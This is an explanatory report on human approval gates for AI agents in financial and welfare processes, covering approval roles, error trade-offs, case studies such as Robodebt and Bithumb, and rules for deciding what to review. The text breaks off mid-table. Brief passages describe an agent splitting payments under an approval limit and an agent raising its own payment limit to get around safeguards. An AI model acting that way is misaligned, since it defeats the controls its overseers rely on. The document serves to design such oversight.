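# Human approval of AI decisions in administrative and financial processes: how wrong approvals happen and how to catch them

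## What a wrong approval is and how an approval step works

Human approval of AI decisions means that an AI system prepares an action and a person decides whether it takes effect. The action may be a payment to a supplier, a decision on a welfare claim or a change to a record. Offices had approval steps long before computers, when one clerk wrote a cheque and another signed it. AI now takes the first clerk's place. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) trace AI in payments back to the 1980s, when American Express used a program of if-then rules to help authorise credit. For decades such programs only helped to judge payments that people had started. An AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software as well as producing text, can start a payment itself.

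An approval gate is a point in a process where an action cannot proceed until a named person approves it. Organisations use gates because people and machines sometimes prepare incorrect actions, and a bad payment is usually easier to stop than to recover.

### One invoice, from receipt to payment

The 2024 version of the European Union's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU institutions spend money, is a convenient example because it assigns the steps of a payment to named roles. Suppose an institution buys 40 laptops and the supplier sends an invoice for €32,000.

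The authorising officer is the official with the power to commit the institution's money. As a first safeguard, before there is an invoice, this officer confirms who the supplier is and enters its bank details in a shared file. When the invoice arrives, the officer's department registers it and must reject it if an essential element, such as the payment instructions, is missing. For an ordinary contract, the institution then has 30 days to finish the remaining steps.

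The maker, the member of staff who proposes the payment, matches the invoice to the contract and enters the amount and the payee. A colleague with the right technical knowledge checks that the 40 laptops arrived and endorses the invoice as "certified correct". Someone who did not start the operation must also verify it. The verifier may not be a subordinate of those who started it, presumably because junior staff find it hard to correct a superior. The authorising officer then approves the payment by issuing a payment order.

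After a payment is approved, a separate official, the accounting officer, makes it, but may do so only if the supplier's details are already in the shared file. No one may be both approver and accounting officer. Someone in accounts later does the reconciliation, which means comparing what was meant to happen with what the records show happened. In this case, they compare the payment orders with the bank statement. This would reveal a payment that went out twice, but not a payment for 40 laptops when only 30 arrived, because the order and the bank statement would agree.

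### One benefit decision

A welfare claim goes through much the same steps. Suppose a woman whose working hours have fallen applies for food benefits. A caseworker, or an AI agent doing the caseworker's job, compares the income she declared with wage records and proposes a refusal because her income appears to be over the limit. Software checks that the file is complete and the arithmetic is correct. A second officer reads the file and approves the refusal. The agency's system closes the case and sends a letter. Later, somebody compares the month's decisions with the letters and payments that went out.

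Now suppose the maker counted a one-off back payment as monthly income, and the woman was entitled to the benefit all along. The officer who approved the proposal to refuse her let through an action that should have been stopped. This is a wrong approval even though the agency refused the benefit and paid out nothing. Reconciliation will not find the error, since the decision and the letter match. It stays in place unless she appeals or somebody re-examines a sample of refusals.

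Demands for money work the same way. In EU institutions, the authorising officer, who approves payments, also issues recovery orders, which are claims for a debt. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, and staff were formally responsible for reviewing them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

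The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the federal food benefit programme SNAP, measures payment errors separately from errors in decisions to turn down, suspend or cut off a household, according to its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. For fiscal 2024, the state table in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* release lists the error rate for these decisions as 18.40% in Idaho, 39.84% in California and 82.30% in Georgia. These rates overstate the share of wrong refusals, because they also count correct decisions reached by an incorrect procedure. Even so, an approval step that covered only payments would miss many errors. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024 covers reviews that can catch mistaken disability awards before they take effect.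 Because these reviews examine only awards, they cannot find disabled people whom a state mistakenly turned down.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

A wrong approval lets through an action that should have been stopped, such as a mistaken refusal, penalty or debt demand. A wrong rejection stops a correct action. Every decision at an approval step is a correct approval, a wrong approval, a correct rejection or a wrong rejection.

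| | Approver lets it through | Approver stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is wrong** | Wrong approval | Error caught |
| **Proposal is correct** | Correct approval | Wrong rejection |

The approver chooses the column without knowing which row a proposal belongs to. Suppose the approver stops any invoice that differs from the original order by more than 5%. Tightening the limit to 1% will catch more overcharging, but it will also stop more legitimate invoices that differ because of a delivery fee or a shift in the exchange rate. A stricter limit moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows, so fewer wrong approvals tend to come with more wrong rejections.

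The trade-off holds only if the approver's evidence stays the same. A delivery note that shows 30 laptops rather than 40 helps the approver tell the rows apart, and can reduce both errors. More time per case may do the same. Telling people to "be more careful" probably just makes them stricter.

### Why a second person checks

Banks call the separation of maker and approver "maker-checker". ServiceNow's *Implementing the 4-eyes policy for approval tasks* (2024), the manual for a workflow product, treats this as another name for the four-eyes rule, under which one person does a task and another reviews and approves it. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent, and that the rule is aimed at both honest mistakes and fraud by insiders. An approver who signs everything without checking it does little against either.

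Separation of duties is the rule that nobody may both prepare and approve the same action. Organisations extend it to the whole transaction process. Columbia University's *Learn about Internal Controls Best Practices* says that no one person should initiate a transaction, approve it, record it, reconcile the balances, handle the assets and review the reports. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties* says that whoever requests a purchase should not approve it. A small office may not have enough staff for this, in which case both universities ask for a detailed supervisory review instead. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat this separation.

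These rules are designed for one person to check another's work, so they don't fully fit AI agents. When an agent prepares a payment and one person approves it, only that person has seen it. If the approver also wrote the agent's instructions, their misunderstanding of, say, a tax rule may affect both the proposal and the check.

An approval gate is a preventive control because it operates before an error takes effect. Reconciliation and audits of past payments are detective controls, which find errors afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient, and notes that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the error is corrected. Some payments may be impossible to correct because the payment system treats them as final once settled. European Union rules also put prevention first. Every operation must be checked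 at least once beforehand, while later checks are optional and may cover only a sample. Detective controls are still useful behind a good gate, because the gate doesn't record the errors it misses and a later check can count them.

### What makes a process human-gated

A practical test of whether a step is a gate is whether the payment waits when the person does nothing. If the payment goes out unless somebody presses "stop", the person is only watching. If the person reads a list of yesterday's payments, the control is detective. A queue that releases payments automatically after 48 hours is not a gate either, even if it has an "approve" button.

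The EDPS uses a wider category, real-time human oversight, for arrangements in which a person can review a system's behaviour and intervene before its output takes effect. This could include someone watching a screen with a stop button. If that person stops paying attention, errors go through, whereas a decision that needs approval is delayed when the approver is absent.

Passing the test does not guarantee much if the approver has no real power to say no. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS advises presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even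 if a person formally approves it. The habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking is known as automation bias.

### When the maker is an AI agent

When a clerk has to type in each payment, the typing limits how many reach the approver. An agent can submit proposals at any hour and in almost any number, but the approver reads no faster than before. Davidovic and Tourpe want human approval for high-risk and high-value payments that agents make, but they consider it insufficient on its own, particularly when time is short or failures come in clusters. They also note that a payment waiting in an approver's queue can leave another party short of cash.

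The quality of the paperwork also becomes a less reliable sign of whether a proposal is right. A clerk who did not understand an invoice often leaves traces, such as an empty field or a clumsy explanation. The language models behind current agents sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible and confident, so a wrong proposal may come with as smooth a justification as a right one. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily read explanation, the accuracy of their choices fell significantly. Choosing a drug is quite different from checking an invoice, but an easily read explanation seems likely to discourage checking in both.

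An AI agent can repeat one error across a whole organisation's work. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule may also misapply it for weeks, but twenty clerks rarely all misunderstand it in the same way, whereas one agent may handle every case. If the agent mistakes credit notes for invoices, it will propose paying each supplier who in fact owes money back. Repetition does make the errors easier to repair, because once somebody recognises the fault, they can search for the other cases. But checking is harder than with ordinary software, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. A correct result on a second run therefore does not show that the first was correct.

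Davidovic and Tourpe would therefore not let agents make irreversible payments directly. In their design, the agent proposes a payment, and a separate layer of software with fixed rules runs the checks and makes the payment.

### A running example: 10,000 payments a month

Suppose an AI agent prepares 10,000 payments a month, of which 1% are wrong. One approver reviews every payment. The approver stops 70% of the wrong ones, a share called the catch rate, and also rejects 2% of the correct ones. These figures are hypothetical.

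There are 100 wrong payments and 9,900 correct ones. The approver misses 30 of the wrong payments (30%) and stops 198 of the correct ones (2%).

| | Approver lets it through | Approver stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong payments** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Correct payments** | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |

So 30 wrong payments go out each month instead of 100, and 198 suppliers with correct invoices have to wait. Nearly three in four of the approver's 268 rejections are mistaken. An approver who reviewed them might reasonably decide to reject less often, and more wrong payments would go out. A stricter approver, who caught 85% of the wrong payments but rejected 6% of the correct ones, would let 15 wrong payments out and hold up 594 correct ones. Either approver would have just under a minute for each of the 10,000 payments, even working 20 eight-hour days without a break.

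An error rate of 1% may be too low. USDA (2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for SNAP in fiscal 2025, including both overpayments and underpayments. That rate measures the share of money rather than of cases, so the comparison is rough. If 10% of the agent's payments were wrong, the same approver would let 300 wrong payments through.

The figure of 30 is also an average. If the 100 wrong payments are unrelated slips, between about 21 and 39 will get past the approver in roughly nineteen months out of twenty. If all 100 come from a single fault in the agent, the approver may recognise it and stop every one, or may miss it and pass every one. An approver who recognises such faults seven times in ten still lets through an average of 30 wrong payments a month, but the number in any given month is either 0 or 100.

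## Estimating the harm one wrong approval can do

The approver in the running example lets through 30 wrong payments a month, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those payments do. Thirty duplicate payments to suppliers who will return the money would take some staff time to sort out, but a single payroll file with the wrong account numbers could leave several hundred people unable to pay their rent. An organisation therefore needs to estimate the harm a wrong approval would do before it decides how thoroughly to check a decision.

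### A rating for decisions

The harm from a wrong approval depends on how much money is involved, but four other factors matter about as much: how many people the approval affects, whether they can absorb the loss, whether anyone can reverse the approval, and how long it stays in effect before someone stops it. The scale below is one simple way to combine these factors. Its money limits are illustrative, and a small charity would set lower ones.

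| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount exposed** | Under $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
| **People reached** | Up to 10 | 11 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| **Victims' ability to absorb the loss** | They barely notice | They borrow or put off other bills | They go without essentials |
| **Reversibility** | The organisation can undo it alone | Other people must cooperate | Much of the harm is permanent |
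| **Time until someone stops it** | Before harm sets in | After some of the harm | After most of the harm |

The rating starts at the highest score among amount, people and ability to absorb. It drops by a point if reversibility and time both score 1, but never below 1, and rises by a point if both score 3. The possible ratings are 1 (low), 2 (moderate), 3 (high) and 4 (severe).

Taking the highest score is safer than averaging. A decision to cut off one disabled man's only income scores 1 for the amount, 1 for the number of people affected and 3 for how hard the loss is to absorb. The average is below 2, even though the decision leaves him unable to buy food.

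People tend to make the same few mistakes when they fill in such a table. For the amount, they enter what they meant to pay instead of the largest sum the system would let through. For the number of people affected, they count only the case in front of them, although a single approval may cover a whole file or a rule. For time, they enter minutes or hours without considering how soon the harm could happen. An hour is soon enough to stop a benefit letter that goes out tomorrow, but too late to stop a payment that the recipient can spend in a minute. The time should also include everything up to the point when someone with the power to stop the error does so, which can be much later than when someone first notices it.

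### Two typing errors

On 6 February 2026 Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out small cash prizes from a promotion when an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. The prizes should have totalled 620,000 won, or $426, according to Kim (2026) for Reuters. Bithumb instead credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion. Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that there were 249 recipients.

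Bithumb once had an approval step that might have caught this. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee five days later that the company had left out its multi-approval system during an upgrade, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). The chief executive also admitted that Bithumb had not set up a separate account for prize money, which could have capped the payout at the prize budget. When a lawmaker asked whether the same mistake could have credited 10 million bitcoin, the answer was "In theory, yes." *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers at the hearing pointed out that the only approval came from an employee at assistant manager level.

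No later check stopped the payout either. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* summarises an analysis by South Korea's central bank, which found that Bithumb compared its internal ledger with its actual coins only once a day. Its fraud detection system also did not work properly. An employee found the error 20 minutes after the payout by looking at a test account, and Bithumb took another 20 minutes to respond. By then some recipients had sold, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange had fallen from about 98 million won to 81 million. Other customers lost around 1 billion won ($700,000) because they sold in a panic or because automatic orders and loan terms forced a sale at the low price.

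These weaknesses were common in the industry. South Korea's Financial Services Commission inspected the country's five large exchanges afterwards. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them reconciled only every 24 hours and that most had inadequate controls on payouts that staff enter by hand. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, Samsung Securities, a Korean broker, made a similar mistake in 2018. It entered a staff dividend of 1,000 won per share as 1,000 shares, crediting employees with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist.

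Bithumb could not have lost the full $40 billion, because it held only about 42,000 bitcoin, nearly all of it belonging to customers. At that day's price this was worth about $2.8 billion, which is a better figure for the amount exposed. Recipients sold 1,788 bitcoin, worth about $120 million. Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the credited coins the same day and covered the rest from its own assets. Three days after the payout, 125 bitcoin were still missing, worth about 13 billion won ($9 million) according to Digital Today. The $40 billion headline figure is more than four thousand times that amount. By June Bithumb had also paid about $1.6 million in compensation.

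In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that two employees missed the error, a third caught it 90 minutes after it posted, and reversing it took several hours. No money left the bank. Citigroup said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment of this size could not have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped it anyway. The claim is believable because no bank has $81 trillion to send, although Citigroup has an interest in making it.

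Bithumb responded in 40 minutes, which was too late because its customers could sell what they had received within minutes. Citigroup took more than twice as long to notice its error but was still in time, because nobody outside the bank had access to the $81 trillion.

Later checks can catch an absurd amount more easily than a plausible one. A wrong payment of $81 million to an outside account would have been more dangerous, because a bank might really make a payment of that size. In 2020 Citigroup mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, and spent two years in court over it.

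### How one rule becomes thousands of wrong decisions

Both typing errors were single events. When somebody approves a rule, the same mistake recurs in every case that meets its terms.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used such a rule. The Department of Human Services wanted to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages. The tax office had records of each person's yearly earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. If the tax office's figure differed from what a recipient had reported, and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

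Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and spent the other half on benefit, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reported $13,000 for the year. The system spread this evenly over 26 fortnights and treated her as having hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefit. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight (a simplified version of such rules), she appears to owe $175 for each of 13 fortnights, or $2,275, and a 10% penalty could be added. In fact she owes nothing. An approver who checked the figures against the tax record would have found no fault, because every figure that went into the calculation was correct.

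Before Robodebt, the department had treated the same mismatches only as a reason to investigate. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. They did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Under Robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent about 20,000 notices a week. It made recipients find the evidence its officers used to gather, and it left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

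The department multiplied the volume by about fifty and removed the enquiries that had made the mismatches useful. It also moved from the most suspicious files to ones that gave much less reason for suspicion. The Royal Commission thought the earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money, which suggests the share of wrong results would have risen even if officers had kept checking.

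Staff who still handled cases could do little about this. A welfare worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In the same excerpts, the Royal Commission interprets a 2015 pilot as showing that 60% of the planned interventions at full scale would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. That is about 520,000 of the 866,857 mismatches.

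The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, gives slightly different figures of A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 faced demands for almost A$752 million. It includes the smaller sum in the larger, so the two should probably not be added together. When the government adopted the package that contained Robodebt, it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

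Refunds averaged about A$1,960 a person, a large sum for someone living on benefits. But refunds could not undo the worst harm. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals for the social services portfolio. The proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change, so ministers who wanted to estimate the harm would have lacked the fact they most needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared. An approver assessing the harm a rule could do should ask to see it applied to a few real cases, including someone with irregular earnings, instead of relying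 on a description of its purpose.

Robodebt also shows that years can pass between noticing an error and stopping it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt.

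In a smaller case in 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families after matching its claims with Home Office travel records. It treated a departure with no recorded return as a sign that the family had emigrated. But some parents had come home by a route that left no record, such as a flight to Dublin and a drive over the border into Northern Ireland, and others had booked a trip and never gone. HMRC apologised and restored payments to families who turned out to be eligible. The benefit is about £26 a week for an eldest child, so the suspensions held back at least £600,000 a week, though some of that was correctly withheld.

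A data match like this can wrongly flag many people even when it is fairly accurate, because most of the people it covers have done nothing unusual. Suppose 1% of a million families have emigrated, and the match finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 28,800 families, and 19,800 of them would not have emigrated.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has emigrated** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
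| **Still lives in the country** | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

Of the 28,800 flagged families, 19,800, or more than two thirds, still live in the country. Somebody who approved the match because it was "98% accurate" for families who had stayed would cut off all 19,800 by mistake. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

An office that gives an AI agent a standing instruction, such as "treat a missing return flight as a departure", is approving the same kind of rule that caused these errors, though none of them came from a modern AI agent. The office should count everyone the rule could affect.

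### The four cases on the scale

With hindsight, the four cases score as follows.

| | Amount | People | Ability to absorb | Reversibility | Time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bithumb** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (high) |
| **Citigroup** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (moderate) |
| **Robodebt** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 (severe) |
| **UK child benefit** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (high) |

Some of these scores are debatable. Nobody seems to know how many Bithumb customers lost money when the price fell, and a child benefit suspension would score 3 for ability to absorb if the family had no savings. Changing either score would not change the overall rating. The Citigroup rating is less certain because it depends on the bank's assurance that the money could not have left. If that were wrong, reversibility would score at least 2 and the decision would be rated high.

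The largest sum by far has the lowest rating, and a benefit of £26 a week has the same rating as a payout of $40 billion. A limit based only on each transaction's amount would reverse this order.

### Why the average loss misleads

Many organisations estimate the harm from a wrong approval by dividing last year's losses by the number of errors. Suppose 30 wrong payments get past the approver in one month, and 29 of them cost $500 each and one costs $2 million.

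The 29 small errors cost $500 each, or $14,500 together, and the large one cost $2,000,000. The total is $2,014,500, so the average is $67,150, which is about 134 times the typical loss and a thirtieth of the large one. Somebody who plans for errors of $67,150 will spend far too much on checking small payments and far too little on checking the large one.

The large error also accounts for more than 99% of the money lost. A second check that stopped all 29 small errors but missed the large one would catch 97% of the errors and prevent less than 1% of the loss, while a check that stopped only the large one would catch 3% of the errors and prevent more than 99% of the loss. Anyone who compared the two checks by the number of errors caught, without weighting each error by its harm, would choose the less useful one.

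Worse, the records may not contain the large error. If each wrong payment has a one in thirty chance of being the large one, about 36% of months with 30 errors will contain none, and in those months the average loss per error is $500. Disasters are rarer. If the $2 million error happens once in ten years, it costs $200,000 a year on average, more than the $180,000 a year from 30 small errors a month, but most years' accounts will not include it.

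Bithumb's history fits this pattern. Its chief executive said that two earlier mistaken payouts were both very small and both recovered. Anyone averaging those losses would have expected almost no loss from the next mistake. Lee reports that Bithumb recorded 14 hacking and system incidents from 2020 to April 2026 and paid about 3.2 billion won in compensation for them. The February payout accounts for about 2.5 billion won of that, which leaves an average of roughly 54 million won ($35,000) for each of the other 13.

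Two estimates are more useful than a single average. The first is the usual monthly cost of small errors, based on past records. The second is the harm from the worst error the system would allow, with a rough guess at how often it might happen. That guess will be poor, and it may have to come from other organisations' accidents. But even if it is wrong by a factor of three, the estimate will account for a large error that an average from a quiet year would miss.

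### Famous cases and ordinary rates

Relying on other organisations' accidents also biases an estimate, because people mostly hear about the spectacular ones. Ordinary errors attract little attention but add up to enormous sums. SNAP, the US food benefit programme, pays out more than $90 billion a year, so its 10.62% payment error rate amounts to roughly $10 billion, about a thousand times the value of the bitcoin that Bithumb was still missing three days after its payout. US federal agencies estimated about $162 billion of improper payments for fiscal 2024.

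An improper payment isn't always a loss to the government. When SNAP underpays, the household loses money, and the federal total of $162 billion includes payments that may have been correct but lacked the paperwork to prove it. It would be wrong to compare that total with Bithumb's missing coins as though both were stolen money.

Errors of $1 billion or more are also more common than the news suggests, although still very rare among the millions of transactions that a large bank handles every day. Citigroup had 10 near misses of that size in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Lake cites. A near miss here is a wrong amount that the bank gets back. The public heard about the $81 trillion error because the *Financial Times* saw internal documents ten months later, and the other nine from 2024 are still little known.

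Official incident counts don't always provide a reliable base rate, because organisations may define incidents differently. South Korea's five large exchanges reported 57 incidents from 2020 to April 2026, or nearly two per exchange each year. But Gopax counted times when customers could not see their balances, while Bithumb counted a system failure only if all users had trouble with core services for at least ten minutes. Anyone using such figures should first check what each organisation counts.

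The famous cases can also lead people to choose the wrong safeguard. A cap on payout size would have stopped the errors at Bithumb and Citigroup, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, where each debt looked plausible, and it would not catch a food benefit that is $80 too high because a caseworker used an old payslip.

Nobody can estimate from these stories how often checkers catch errors, either. Two Citigroup employees missed an erroneous $81 trillion entry, but it would not have become a story if the first checker had caught it. Nobody outside the bank knows how many such entries first checkers catch, so the case doesn't show that having a second person check is ineffective.

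## Deciding which decisions need a person's approval

Once an organisation has estimated the harm from a wrong approval, it can set a rough threshold for human review by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Five minutes of a reviewer's time probably costs more than it saves on a $40 refund, but costs little compared with the possible loss on a $4 million transfer.

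### The break-even rule

The calculation compares the expected cost of one proposal with and without review.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | Chance that the proposal is wrong | 1% |
| **d** | Catch rate | 70% |
| **L** | Loss if a wrong proposal goes through | Unknown |
| **c** | Cost of one review | $4 |
| **f** | Chance that the approver rejects a correct proposal | 2% |
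| **R** | Cost of rejecting a correct proposal | $50 |

Without review, the expected cost is p·L. With review, the organisation always pays c. If the proposal is wrong, the approver misses it with probability 1 − d, which adds p·(1 − d)·L. If it is correct, the approver may still reject it, which adds (1 − p)·f·R. Review therefore pays when

p·L > c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·R

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves

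**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R**

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

The values of p, d and f in the table come from the running example of 10,000 payments a month. The $4 is the cost of five minutes of an approver's time at $48 an hour, and the $50 is a guess at the cost of sorting out a correct invoice that was wrongly rejected. The right side is $4 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $50 = $4.99, and the left side is 0.01 × 0.7 × L = 0.007 × L. Review saves money if L is above $4.99 ÷ 0.007, which is about $713.

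Reviewing all 10,000 payments in a month costs $49,900, and the approver stops 70 wrong ones. If each of those would have lost the organisation $500, the review saves $35,000, which is $14,900 less than it costs. At $2,000 each, it saves $140,000, which is $90,100 more than it costs.

The break-even loss depends heavily on p. If only 0.1% of proposals are wrong, it rises to about $7,140, and if 10% are wrong, it falls to $70. A limit that made sense when an agent was new may be far too strict a year later. The catch rate also matters, and most organisations have never measured theirs. If it were 30% instead of 70%, the break-even loss would be about $1,660.

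The same reasoning applies when comparing two approvers. The stricter approver in the running example catches 15 more wrong payments a month but also rejects 396 more correct ones, which costs $19,800. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if each wrong payment would lose more than $1,320.

### Where the rule fails

An organisation rarely knows an agent's true error rate, p. Suppose it checks 300 of the agent's proposals thoroughly and finds no errors. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks with no errors. By then the supplier may have updated the model, and the old sample would be weak evidence about the new version.

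The rule is also unreliable when losses can be extreme. In the month described earlier, one of 30 errors cost $2 million. If L is the typical loss of $500, reviewing everything loses money, but if L is the average loss of $67,150, which includes the $2 million error, reviewing everything saves about $4.7 million a month at a cost of $49,900.

Minimising the average loss can be the wrong goal, even with good figures. The break-even rule treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $500. A charity with $2 million in reserves should not treat them as equivalent, because losing $5 million would force it to close. For losses that an organisation could not survive, I would require approval regardless of the rule, preferably along with a software limit that makes the loss impossible.

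Harm to people's rights is a more basic problem. Suppose an agent wrongly proposes to refuse a woman food benefits worth $250 a month. If the agency counts only its own money, the refusal saves it that amount, so L is negative and review never looks worth its cost. L has to include her loss, but some of that loss can't sensibly be given a dollar value. She may also have a legal right to have a person involved, however rarely the agent errs.

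### Ways of choosing what to review

**Reviewing every action** suits small volumes. It is simple, and nobody has to guess which cases are risky. But 10,000 five-minute reviews a month take 833 hours, which is the work of more than five full-time approvers, and people who see mostly correct proposals tend to stop reading them.

**Amount thresholds.** An organisation could start with the break-even figure of $713 as its limit, but it often loses less than the full payment. If it usually recovers 90% of a mistaken payment, it should start reviewing at about $7,130.

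People can split payments to stay under a limit. Where payments over $10,000 need approval, a manager in a hurry can divide a $24,000 invoice into three payments of $8,000. An AI agent could do the same without intending to evade the check, for instance by paying each line of the invoice separately. Software can prevent this by adding up everything sent to the same bank account over, say, 30 days and applying the limit to the total. Matching payments by account works better than by name, since one recipient can trade under several names. Comparing the number of payments just below and just above the limit can also reveal splitting. If 70 fall between $9,000 and $10,000 and only 12 between $10,000 and $11,000, somebody is probably splitting them.

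Since amount limits also miss schemes like Robodebt, a rule that applies to thousands of cases needs its own approval.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026 by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether anyone can undo them. Drafting a memo for a person is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. The paper treats changes to access permissions as irreversible and as a source of further risk. This seems right, because an agent that can raise its own payment limit can get around most other safeguards.

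Closing a benefit claim is harder to reverse than the draft's "semi-reversible" rating for closing a case suggests. The agency can reopen the case in a minute, but that doesn't undo the harm to a claimant who has gone weeks without food.

**New payees.** If a supplier has received forty payments into the same account without complaint, the account is probably right. A new or recently changed account has no such record, and fraudsters often impersonate suppliers to get their bank details changed. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly payments go to new or changed accounts and 40 of these are wrong (8%), while 60 of the other 9,500 are wrong (0.63%). With the other figures unchanged, review is worth its cost above $88 for the first group and above about $1,130 for the second. A single limit of $713 would let through payments to new or changed accounts that are worth reviewing, and would send reviewers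 payments to established accounts that aren't.

The approver should check a supplier's bank account when it first enters the supplier file, as the authorising officer in an EU institution does. Otherwise, an approver may confirm the amount and invoice number of a payment going to a thief.

An agent can attach a confidence figure to each proposal, and software can send only those with low confidence to a person. This confidence-based routing directs attention to the proposals most likely to be wrong, provided that the figures reflect the actual chance of error. The EDPS recommends that systems give confidence scores, but it warns that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person.

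To test the figures, an organisation can take past proposals, have people establish which were wrong, and group them by the confidence that the agent stated at the time. The results might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Wrong | Actually correct | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99% or more** | 8,000 | 40 | 99.5% | $1,427 |
| **90% to under 99%** | 1,500 | 30 | 98.0% | $356 |
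| **Under 90%** | 500 | 30 | 94.0% | $118 |

The first check is calibration, meaning whether proposals with a stated confidence of 95% are correct about 95% of the time. The second is whether errors are concentrated in the low-confidence groups. An agent that states 99% for every proposal and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which proposals need a person's approval.

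In this example the confidence figures do separate good proposals from bad ones, since the lowest group has twelve times the error rate of the highest. Yet 40 of the 100 errors are in the highest group. If a person reviewed only the 500 proposals under 90% and caught 70% of the errors in them, they would stop 21 errors and the other 79 would go out. A better use of the figures is to set a separate amount limit for each group, as in the last column.

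The highest-confidence group is the hardest to test because errors there are rare. A sample of 600 would contain about three errors, which is consistent with a true error rate from 0.1% to 1.5%. An agent that mistakes credit notes for invoices may give them the same confidence scores as real invoices, and a forged invoice that copies a supplier's usual layout will probably score well too. It is reasonable to add cases to the approval queue because of low confidence, but I would not remove a new payee or an irreversible payment from the queue because of high confidence.

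Whatever the mix, a person should also review a random sample of the proposals that skip approval. Otherwise, the organisation has no estimate of p for those proposals.

### Five tiers of autonomy

The choice of which decisions need a person's approval determines how much an agent does on its own. Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers for financial agents, adapted from the levels engineers use for automated driving.

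| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T0** | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Drafts an earnings summary that an analyst publishes |
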